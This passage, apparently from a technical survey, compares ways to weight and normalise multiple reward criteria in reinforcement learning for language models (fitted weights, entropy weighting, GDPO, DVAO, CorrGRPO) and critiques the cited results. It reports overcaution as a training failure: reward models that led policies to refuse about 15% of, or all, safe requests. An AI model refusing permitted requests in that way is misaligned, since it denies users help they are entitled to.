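The rankings came from a written policy instead of people's choices. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model produced four answers to order. If the request called for a refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with random faults such as scolding the user, and one answer with the forbidden content. The fit minimised a *hinge loss*, averaged over pairs in which the policy ranks answer $a$ above answer $b$:

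$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - [R(a) - R(b)]\big).$$

A pair contributes nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss still favours widening the lead. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a forbidden answer 1.5 points above a proper refusal. The rules must then favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points for it to lead by 1. The fitted weights therefore depend on the helpfulness model's errors, so a new helpfulness model requires refitting them.

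With so few parameters, the fit took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. Mu and colleagues chose the strongest weight penalty that did not increase errors on held-out pairs. They could also check the ranking before reinforcement learning by counting how often a flawed answer outscored the ideal one.

In human evaluations, the model trained with the fitted rules scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe content with not refusing safe requests. The model trained on human safety labels scored 91.7 because it refused about 15% of safe requests. The model trained with the helpfulness reward alone scored 95.8, which is 1.3 below the fitted rules, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. Mu and colleagues also tried evenly spaced, hand-set weights for five classes of answer. Models trained with these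 weights generally refused more safe requests than the model with fitted weights, although a version with weights ten times as large matched the safety of the human-label model while refusing far less.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang and colleagues published ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads, in the same year. Its gating network, which sets the weights for each prompt, has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained it on ten preference datasets while keeping the rest of the model frozen.

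Most of the heads gave higher scores to longer answers. Because the gate's weights can't be negative, no combination of them could subtract this bias. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected each head before weighting it:

$$r_j' = r_j - \lambda_j\, r_{\text{verbosity}},$$

where $\lambda_j$ makes the correlation between the corrected score and the verbosity score zero on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. If this is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\lambda_j$ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. Wang and colleagues used rank correlation, for which $\lambda_j$ has to be found by search.

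ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original version of RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its underlying network, which is the same size, scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gate from that of the 19 heads or the verbosity correction. The correction removes the length bias only on average over the reference data, and it also removes some credit for answers that are longer because they are more complete.

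### What has followed

Later work has fitted weights to many more criteria and used them to study judges as well as for training. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, used 21 language models as judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Even when two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons on which both gave a consistent verdict, so much of their disagreement was about how much each attribute mattered. Logistic regressions on each judge's choices confirmed this, with weights that differed substantially between judges.

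Cao and colleagues then fitted new weights to the preference labels of each of 17 datasets, leaving the attribute judgments unchanged. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. One dataset, RM-Bench, had such obvious differences in style that the fit was almost perfect for several judges. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 points. The baseline was each judge's own overall verdict, so these gains don't measure how much better the fitted weights were than equal ones.

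For all four judges tested, reweighting with 256 labels per dataset was more accurate than fine-tuning the judge on the same labels, so a few hundred comparisons are enough to fit weights. With all of the roughly 35,000 labels, fine-tuning was more accurate for three of the four judges.

Other methods use no human choices. *From Constitutions to Control*, described earlier, fits weights to a language model's rankings of answers. *Not All Criteria Matter* instead has a language model judge which criterion in each pair matters more, with the pair presented in both orders. A matrix records a fixed ratio $\alpha$ in favour of the winner, or 1 if the two verdicts disagree, and the weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector. For three criteria with a clear order of importance and $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The method works for a rubric that belongs to a single prompt,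 and takes 90 queries for ten criteria. But as with direct weighting by a model, the weights reflect the language model's judgements of what matters and are not tested against people's actual choices.

### When the fit gives negative weights

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers, using a reward with nine components. Eight measured how much of a review consisted of things like criticism, praise or suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measured how much the review's wording overlapped with the paper's. They set the weights using people's votes between pairs of reviews.

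| Component | Plain Bradley-Terry fit | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| Examples | −0.74 | 0.01 |
| Importance and relevance | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Materials and methods | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Praise | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Presentation | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Results and discussion | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Suggestions | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Overlap with the paper (METEOR) | 1.21 | 8.67 |

Five of the nine weights in the plain fit were negative, so the reward would have penalised a review for giving examples. Taechoyotin and Acuna did not consider this sensible. For the final weights, they required every weight to be non-negative, treated ties as a third outcome, rescaled the weights to add up to about nine and gave each component a small minimum weight. This version predicted the votes better, with an F1 score of 0.57 compared with 0.43, but several things had changed at once, so the comparison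 does not show which change helped.

The constraint removed the negative signs and left nearly all the weight on one component, overlap. This is partly because overlap scores are small. They average 0.026 in human reviews, while several other components average between 0.1 and 0.6, so overlap needs a large weight to have any influence. When Taechoyotin and Acuna refitted on rescaled scores, overlap still had the largest weight, but it was about eight times the next largest instead of 58 times. Despite its low scores, overlap supplies about four-fifths of the average human review's reward at the final weights.

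Taechoyotin and Acuna then trained one policy with the fitted weights and another with equal weights. The policy with fitted weights wrote long, redundant reviews, and they judged the equal-weight policy's reviews to be better, based on their own reading rather than a blind test. The result is still a useful warning that the weights that best predict votes can produce worse reviews. The cross-validation used only 130 comparisons, which is very few for nine weights.

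A negative weight can have two different causes. People may dislike the quality, as Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest voters did with criticism in reviews. Or the quality may often appear alongside another that the fit has already credited. Counting how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer, among pairs whose answers differ on the criterion, can distinguish these causes. If they preferred it more than half the time, the negative weight comes from overlap with other criteria. If less than half, either people dislike the quality or the judge is measuring something else. A non-negativity constraint sets the weight to zero in both cases, which hides the difference.

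### Weights from the entropy of ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, looked for a way to recognise unreliable criteria without fitting. They used ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding stereotypes. Llama3-70B rated the answers in 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on each rule. For every rule they calculated how often the preferred answer had the higher rating, and the *entropy* of the ratings:

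$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \ln p_k(z),$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers with rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings spread evenly over all possible values.

Rules with higher entropy predicted people's choices less accurately. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, HH-RLHF, and −0.96 on the other, PKU-SafeRLHF. With a smaller rating model and 20 rules, it was −0.89 on a larger version of HH-RLHF. The method they built on this, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) published as *ENCORE*, gives rule $k$ the weight

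$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2.$$

A rule whose entropy is 1 higher than another's gets 61% as much weight. If the ratings come in steps of 0.1, entropy can't exceed ln 11, or about 2.4, so the largest weight is at most 3.3 times the smallest. ENCORE is therefore a fairly mild adjustment to equal weights.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about fitting rule weights by gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss. If a rule on average rates the preferred and the rejected answer equally, its weight stays near zero because the positive and negative terms in the gradient cancel. The theorem assumes that the weight starts near zero, that the dataset is large, and that the rule's rating differences are nearly independent of the errors made by the other rules.

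The theorem holds for a rule that rates at random, but a rule with high entropy doesn't necessarily rate at random. A rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 in exactly the order people prefer. It would have the highest possible entropy and perfect accuracy, and a Bradley-Terry fit would give it a large weight. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight under ENCORE, although it can't rank anything. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice and add that such ratings may reflect a confident judgment that all the answers comply. But criteria often saturate as training goes on. A later section compares ENCORE with weighting by variance, which favours many of the criteria that ENCORE penalises.

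The method's main support is therefore empirical. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks for reward models with the same ten heads.

| Weighting | Requests to decline (Do Not Answer) | Safe requests to answer (XSTest) | All five safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random rule | 66.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Gating network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
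| Average of the five lowest-entropy rules | 90.4 | 68.8 | 87.3 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

ENCORE's 3-point lead over equal weights comes mostly from one task, Do Not Answer. On the three tasks not shown, equal weights, the gating network and ENCORE are within a point of each other. Li and colleagues also report a gain with a second underlying model, from 77.7 to 83.1. But the five task scores given for the 83.1 result are identical to those for the 87.3 result in the table, so at least one of these rows contains an error. Li and colleagues did not test ten fixed weights fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the case their theorem describes. So someone who already has preference labels can't tell from these results whether entropy weighting is better than an ordinary fit.

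### Criteria that seldom differ

The precision of a fitted weight depends on how many pairs differ on its criterion. If the criteria are independent and the choices are close to even, the standard error of a weight is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of differing pairs. With 500 pairs of answers and a pass rate of 50%, about 250 pairs differ on the criterion and the standard error is 0.13. At a pass rate of 95%, about 48 pairs differ and the standard error is 0.29. At 99%, about ten pairs differ and the standard error is 0.63, which is too large to distinguish a weight of 1 from zero.

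A low count of differing pairs is the simplest warning that a weight may be unreliable. Another is that the weight changes a lot when the developer fits random halves of the data separately. Cao and colleagues ran this check on the weights fitted to each judge's own choices and found a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986 with their large dataset. But when they fitted weights to only 32 labels per dataset, two of the four judges became less accurate than they had been without reweighting.

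Regularization limits the damage, but the usual kind pulls every weight towards zero. That is dangerous for a safety requirement that almost every answer meets, because the lack of data then looks like a lack of importance. A better choice is to pull the weights towards the hand-set ones, $w_j^0$, by adding

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j (w_j - w_j^0)^2$$

to the loss. Suppose that only three pairs differ on a criterion, that they differ on nothing else, and that people preferred the passing answer each time. Without a penalty the weight grows without limit. With $\lambda = 1$, pulling towards zero gives a weight of 0.88, and pulling towards a hand-set weight of 2 gives 2.28. If no pairs differ, the weights are 0 and 2. The hand-set weights must be on the same scale as the fitted ones for this to make sense.

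### Criteria that pass and fail together

If two criteria always have the same verdict, the data can determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 3 and 0, of 1.5 and 1.5, and of 5 and −2 all predict the same choices. When the criteria are similar but not identical, the fit has one best answer, but a few pairs can change it a lot. A correlation of 0.9 between the score differences on two criteria multiplies the standard error of each weight by 2.3, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by 7.

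The accuracy of the fit doesn't reveal this problem. The signs are a large positive weight on one criterion and a negative weight on a similar one, or two weights that change between halves of the data while their sum stays the same. This causes trouble in reinforcement learning, because the policy can satisfy one criterion without the other, even if the two usually went together in the preference data. With weights of 5 and −2, the policy gets more reward by satisfying the first criterion and failing the second than by satisfying both.

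A squared penalty on the weights (L2) divides the total weight evenly between identical criteria. A penalty on their absolute sizes (L1) doesn't determine the division, and in practice it often puts all the weight on one criterion. A non-negativity constraint rules out weights of 5 and −2 but still allows 3 and 0. The developer can also merge the criteria and fit a single weight.

Overlap between criteria matters even without fitting, because equal weights count the shared quality twice. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, correct for this using only the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the criteria, which requires no preference labels. Their weights are $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.9, the third is independent and all have a variance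 of 1, the weights are 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The correlated pair has a total weight of 1.45 instead of 2.

With GPT-4o as the judge, these weights picked the preferred answer in 73.7% of 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Weights chosen by a language model reached 72.6%, and equal weights reached 71.2%. On JudgeBench, the accuracies were 73.3%, 72.4% and 70.0% respectively, but that test had only 350 pairs, so the lead over the weights chosen by a language model is about three pairs.

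*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles. It removes exact duplicates but keeps other overlapping criteria, because agreement between roles can be a sign that a quality is important. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives a counterexample in which three criteria all reward the same recommendation and the less informative answer wins. Preference data can help to settle such cases because they determine the total weight of the overlapping criteria well, even when they can't determine how to divide it.

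To divide the weight between two criteria, the developer needs pairs of answers that separate them. One can take an answer that meets both, edit it to fail just one without changing anything else, including length, and ask people which version they prefer. Because the versions differ on only one criterion, the others can't affect the estimate. If a share $q$ of people prefer the unedited answer, the fitted weight is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, or 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. If everyone prefers it, these pairs show that the weight is positive but not how large it is. The developer then needs pairs that force a trade-off, such as one answer that gives the right diagnosis and another that considers other medicines.

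### Answers from a different model

Weights describe choices between the answers in the dataset, and may not hold for answers that a policy writes later. Cao and colleagues found that even the direction of some attributes differs between human preferences and benchmarks. More verbose answers tended to be preferred in Nectar, whose labels come from an AI, and rejected in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from a benchmark. A single verbosity weight, or a single correction like ArmoRM's, would be wrong for one of these datasets.

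The policy can also move beyond the range of the data. On a set of conference papers, reviews from earlier systems and from people had average overlap scores between 0.009 and 0.067. The policy that Taechoyotin and Acuna trained with fitted weights reached 0.152. A linear reward gives an increase in overlap the same value at 0.152 as at 0.03, and no vote had tested whether that was right.

Gaps in the data can do even more harm. The first time Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels, the model refused every safe request in their evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety labels made up just 1% of its training data. For every safe request, Mu and colleagues replaced one flawed answer with a refusal, then retrained the reward model, and the new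 policy no longer refused everything. This happened in a full reward model, but fitted criterion weights can fail in the same way. If no pair contains a needless refusal, the data can't determine how heavily to penalize one.

A developer can detect the problem by collecting a small number of new comparisons between the current policy's answers and measuring how often the fitted weights predict them. If accuracy is much lower than on the original held-out pairs, the weights don't transfer. The developer can then refit them with the new pairs included, along with constructed examples of faults that the policy doesn't show yet. The same check is needed when the judge changes. When two judges in the study by Cao and colleagues preferred different answers, they agreed on which one was factually more accurate only 64.2% of the time, so a weight fitted to one judge's accuracy scores may not suit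 another's.

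## Putting the criteria on a common scale

A weight multiplies a criterion's scores, so its effect depends on how widely those scores vary. Suppose a developer trains a model to call software tools, using a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. With equal weights, correctness can change the total by 6 points and format by only 1.

Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. A pass/fail criterion with pass rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a criterion that half the group passes spreads the rewards 1.5 times as far as an equally weighted one that seven in eight pass. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn symbolic music into programs, standardises each score separately because high-variance scores can otherwise dominate the advantage.

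### Summing before or after standardising

GRPO adds up the weighted scores and then standardises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reversed the order. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, standardises each score within the group and then adds the results. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of rollout $i$ on criterion $j$, and let $\bar s_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the group's mean and standard deviation on that criterion. The two advantages are

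$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j (s_{ij} - \bar s_j)}{\text{std}\big(\sum_j w_j s_j\big)}, \qquad A_i^{\text{GDPO}} = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{s_{ij} - \bar s_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

GDPO then standardises the advantages over the whole batch to keep them from growing with the number of criteria. This last step divides every advantage by the same number, so it doesn't change how the answers to one prompt compare.

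Liu and colleagues introduce the method with an example of two rollouts and two equally weighted pass/fail criteria. The table gives the size of the advantage, which is positive for the better rollout and negative for the other. The standard deviations are sample standard deviations.

| Points of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
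| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

They argue that a lead of two criteria should produce a stronger signal than a lead of one, and GRPO gives both the same advantages. But all three methods favour the same rollout in every row. The methods differ in how much this prompt counts relative to the other prompts in the batch, and GRPO without the division already counts a lead of two twice as much as a lead of one.

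With more rollouts, GDPO can also change how answers to the same prompt compare, although one of the paper's examples is wrong. In it, two of three rollouts satisfy only the first criterion and the third satisfies only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO does, but with equal weights its advantages are also zero, because the verdicts on the two criteria are exact opposites and their standardised scores cancel.

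In the headache group from earlier, all eight rollouts mention the emergency symptoms, so only the other three criteria vary. The variance shares are valid only if the criteria are independent.

| Criterion | Weight | Passes (of 8) | Share of variance, GRPO | Share of variance, GDPO | Gain from passing, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: other medicines | 3 | 7 | 29% | 47% | 9.1 |
| C: correct diagnosis | 3 | 4 | 67% | 47% | 6.0 |
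| D: headache diary | 1 | 1 | 3% | 5% | 3.0 |

GDPO divides the gain from passing a criterion by $\sigma_j$, so criteria with equal weights contribute equally to the variance. Passing B is therefore worth 1.5 times as much as passing C.

Suppose one answer accounts for the user's other medicines but gets the diagnosis wrong, another gets the diagnosis right but ignores the other medicines, and neither suggests a diary. Both earn 8 of the 12 points, and GRPO gives each an advantage of −0.68. GDPO gives the first −2.2 and the second −5.3 before the batch step. It strongly favors the answer with the wrong diagnosis because ignoring the other medicines is the rarer fault in this group.

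*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) treats such ties as a defect of GRPO. The researchers trained models to describe images, scoring accuracy, coverage and language separately, and proved that GRPO can't distinguish two captions with the same total score. Whether such a tie is a defect depends on what the weights mean. The tie is correct if the clinician gave B and C equal weights because the two omissions are equally bad for patients. But if the weights are meant to set each criterion's share of the training signal, GDPO follows them more closely.

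GDPO also lets overlapping criteria count a shared quality twice, because standardising leaves their correlations unchanged, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. If two of three equally weighted criteria have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent of both, the summed advantage has a covariance of 1.9 with each of the first two and 1 with the third.

### GDPO in training

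The tool-calling example comes from the first experiment by Liu and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

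With the 3B version, accuracy rose from 39.2% under GRPO to 40.9% under GDPO, and correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training. A more specific possible explanation is that, without division by the standard deviation, groups whose rollouts differ only in format have little influence on training. Dropping the division changes only how much each group counts. When four rollouts are equally correct and differ only in format, their rewards differ by at most 1, while in other groups they can differ by up to 7. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the rewards in both kinds of group on the same scale.

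A simpler remedy would be to divide the correctness score by 6, so that both scores have a range of 1. The comparison doesn't include this, so it can't show how much of GDPO's gain comes from the difference in range.

The mathematics experiment avoids this problem because both of its rewards, for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens, are 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong school students, with the share of overlong answers in brackets.

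| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made the answers much shorter but reduced accuracy somewhat, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. On the four easier benchmarks the differences were mostly smaller, and GRPO was slightly ahead in several cases. Under either method, the 1.5B model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps. Its accuracy fell during that time and then recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

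To make the 7B model put accuracy first, Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently raise it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. This is probably because the policy can keep nearly every answer short at the higher weights, so the length weight matters only in the few groups where an answer runs over.

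Giving the length reward only for correct answers, a form of gate, worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the gate, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight became a usable control. The gate improved GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, more than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO with the original reward.

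Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on coding, rewarding the share of tests passed and, for fully correct programs only, brevity. On four benchmarks, the model's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. When they added a third reward for programs that run without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but with GDPO the share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and the share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

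In TRL, a widely used training library, setting `multi_objective_aggregation` to `normalize_then_sum` turns on GDPO, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

### The noise from small standard deviations

Dividing by a criterion's standard deviation enlarges rare differences. If exactly one of $G$ rollouts fails a pass/fail criterion, its standardised score is

$$-\sqrt{G-1},$$

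which is −2.65 for eight rollouts and −3.87 for 16. Each of the seven passing rollouts in a group of eight gets +0.38. The failing rollout's score is the same whether it left out an essential warning or the judge misread a good answer.

GRPO has the same problem when nothing else in the rubric varies. When other criteria vary, their spread enlarges GRPO's denominator and reduces the problem. Failing B in the headache group contributes −1.44 to the advantage under GRPO, and −1.82 under GDPO if the other groups in the batch have a similar spread. The gap is wider in longer rubrics and larger groups. For example, with 16 rollouts and 20 independent criteria of equal weight, 19 of which have pass rates of 50%, a single failure on the twentieth contributes −0.43 under GRPO and −0.87 under GDPO.

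*RAGEN-2* gives a lower bound on the noise in the estimated gradient when the advantage is divided by the standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\text{RV}}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2.$$

$g$ is the true gradient for a prompt and $\hat g$ is its estimate from $K$ rollouts. RV is the variance of the reward across the policy's answers, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the part of that variance that comes from noise, and $s$ is the direction in parameter space that makes a rollout more probable. The division magnifies a fixed amount of noise more when RV is smaller.

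The bound covers a single reward, but GDPO divides each criterion by its own standard deviation, so the ratio matters for each criterion separately. Suppose the judge gets 2% of verdicts wrong at random. Noise then makes up about 8% of the variance of a criterion that half the answers truly satisfy, and all of the variance of one that every answer satisfies. The noise variance is the same for both criteria before the division, but afterwards it is about 13 times as large for the one that every answer satisfies. In about 15% of groups of eight, the judge would wrongly fail at least one answer on that criterion, and each such error would push the policy away from a good answer.

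*RAGEN-2* also measured gradients during training. It sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and found that the reward part of the gradient grew with the variance. That part was still substantial when the variance was near zero and the rewards contained almost no useful information.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using only a quarter of the prompts at each step. Training on the two quarters with the most reward variance produced success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division, because groups with little variance also contain less to learn.

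Filtering out low-variance prompts raised the average peak success rate on four tasks by 3.7 points with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, and by 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't. That difference fits the theory, but the filter must also help in other ways, because PPO gained 6.9 points without dividing by a group's standard deviation.

GDPO's batch step can enlarge the advantages further. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) works out the case of a single criterion. If only $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch have any variance, the batch step multiplies GRPO's advantages by

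$$\sqrt{B/M}.$$

When only a quarter of the groups vary, their advantages double. As a criterion saturates, fewer groups vary, and the remaining differences, which are most likely to be judge errors, get larger.

GDPO also does not equalise the criteria's contributions over the whole batch. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that a criterion's contribution to the sum of squared advantages is proportional to the number of groups in which it varies. If two criteria have equal weights, one that varies in 90% of groups contributes nine times as much as one that varies in 10%.

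A fixed scale avoids amplifying rare failures on individual criteria. The developer can divide each score by its possible range, or by a standard deviation measured once on a large sample before training. Pass/fail criteria already share a range of 1 and need no rescaling. A fixed scale corrects for differences in units but not in difficulty, which the developer would have to handle through the weights.

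### Keeping the sum and changing the denominator

Two other methods keep GRPO's weighted sum in the numerator and replace only the denominator. Every answer to a prompt shares that denominator, so replacing it changes how much each prompt influences the update but not the relative credit that different criteria get within a group.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, present their method as a weighted sum of standardised scores, like GDPO's, but with the weights

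$$\tilde w_j = \frac{w_j \sigma_j}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}.$$

The aim is to give more weight to criteria with high variance, on the grounds that they carry a stronger signal. GDPO does the opposite and equalises them. But multiplying a standardised score by $\sigma_j$ simply undoes the standardising, so the advantage becomes

$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j (s_{ij} - \bar s_j)}{\sum_j w_j \sigma_j}.$$

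DVAO's advantage has the same numerator as GRPO's. Its denominator is the sum of the weighted standard deviations, which is never smaller than the standard deviation of the total, so DVAO's advantages are never larger than GRPO's. In the headache group, the answer that satisfies A, B and C gets an advantage of 0.62 instead of 0.96.

DVAO shrinks advantages most, relative to GRPO, when criteria conflict. With two criteria of equal weight and variance, DVAO's advantages are half the size of GRPO's when the correlation between the criteria is −0.5, and 13% smaller when it is +0.5. This may help when short answers tend to be wrong, because updates are weaker on problems where brevity and accuracy conflict.

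Jiang and colleagues tested this on mathematics, with rewards for accuracy and brevity. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy, 4B | Within length limit, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Within length limit, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward only | 39.9 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| Sum, then standardise | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
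| Standardise, then sum | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

DVAO was 1.2 to 3.2 points more accurate than the ordinary sum and kept more answers within the limit. The order of summing and standardising changed accuracy by less than a point.

Models trained with GDPO were much less accurate than the untrained models, although Liu and colleagues found GDPO better than GRPO on a similar task. GDPO differs from the method in the row above mainly in the batch step. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this step, so the two papers disagree about its effect. The $\sqrt{B/M}$ factor could explain the low accuracy if most groups tied on length and the few that didn't got very large advantages, but Jiang and colleagues don't test this.

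DVAO doesn't remove the noise from rare failures. If only one criterion varies within a group, DVAO's denominator equals GRPO's, and a single failure among eight responses still gets an advantage of −2.65. If nine independent criteria of equal weight and variance vary, DVAO's advantages are a third of GRPO's. A group whose scores differ only because of one judge error therefore has three times as much influence, relative to a group where all nine criteria vary, as it would under GRPO.

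Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances. A reward with a large scale can therefore dominate GRPO's denominator. In their example with four rollouts and three rewards, the first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and the third has a much larger scale. The third reward's variance alone accounts for 91% of the covariance sum, so the close relationship between the other two hardly affects the result. They replace the covariances with correlations $\rho_{jk}$, which don't depend on scale:

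$$A_i^{\text{CorrGRPO}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j (s_{ij} - \bar s_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k} \rho_{jk}} + \varepsilon}.$$

Criteria that don't vary within the group count as zero in the correlation sum. A reward with a large scale no longer dominates the denominator, but it still dominates the numerator, and the numerator determines which answers the update favours. Hu and colleagues prove that each group's gradient has the same direction as GRPO's, apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

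CorrGRPO doesn't magnify a single rare failure. When only one criterion varies, the denominator is about 1, and one failing rollout in a group of eight gets −0.875 times the criterion's weight. But the denominator doesn't scale with the reward, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every advantage by 10. If the rubric divides its reward by the total weight, saturated criteria therefore dilute the signal from the criteria that still vary, an effect that GRPO's division cancels.

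The denominator can also become too small. If only two criteria vary and their verdicts are exact opposites, the correlations sum to zero. With unequal weights the numerator isn't zero, so only the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the advantages finite.

In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on programming problems, using seven rewards, including whether the code runs, whether it passes every test and how fast it is. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

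| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every model size, while GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only at 7B. CorrGRPO's average over two tool-calling benchmarks was 1.8 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO's. In a test of whether agents complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% with a 3B model but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% with an 8B model. The tables give no error ranges, and such large differences between models suggest that single runs vary a lot.

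The CorrGRPO and DVAO papers both report improvements over GRPO, but a single explanation is hard to fit to both results. When criteria conflict, CorrGRPO's denominator shrinks and its updates grow, as in GRPO. DVAO's denominator ignores correlation, so its updates in these cases are smaller than GRPO's. Much of the gain may come from changing the overall size of the updates, and a comparison at several learning rates could test this.

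GDPO's results on rubrics are also mixed. In the 14B HealthBench runs by Montero and colleagues described earlier, its best checkpoint scored lower than the best one trained with the ordinary weighted sum, and its scores collapsed just as badly by the end. GDPO is most clearly justified when criteria have different ranges, but rubric criteria are usually all pass/fail already.

### Training on one class of criteria at a time

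Another way to keep some criteria from dominating others is to train on different classes of criteria separately. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* proposes ARL-RR, which sorts the criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. ARL-RR trains on one class per epoch, and the reward is the weighted average of only that class's criteria.

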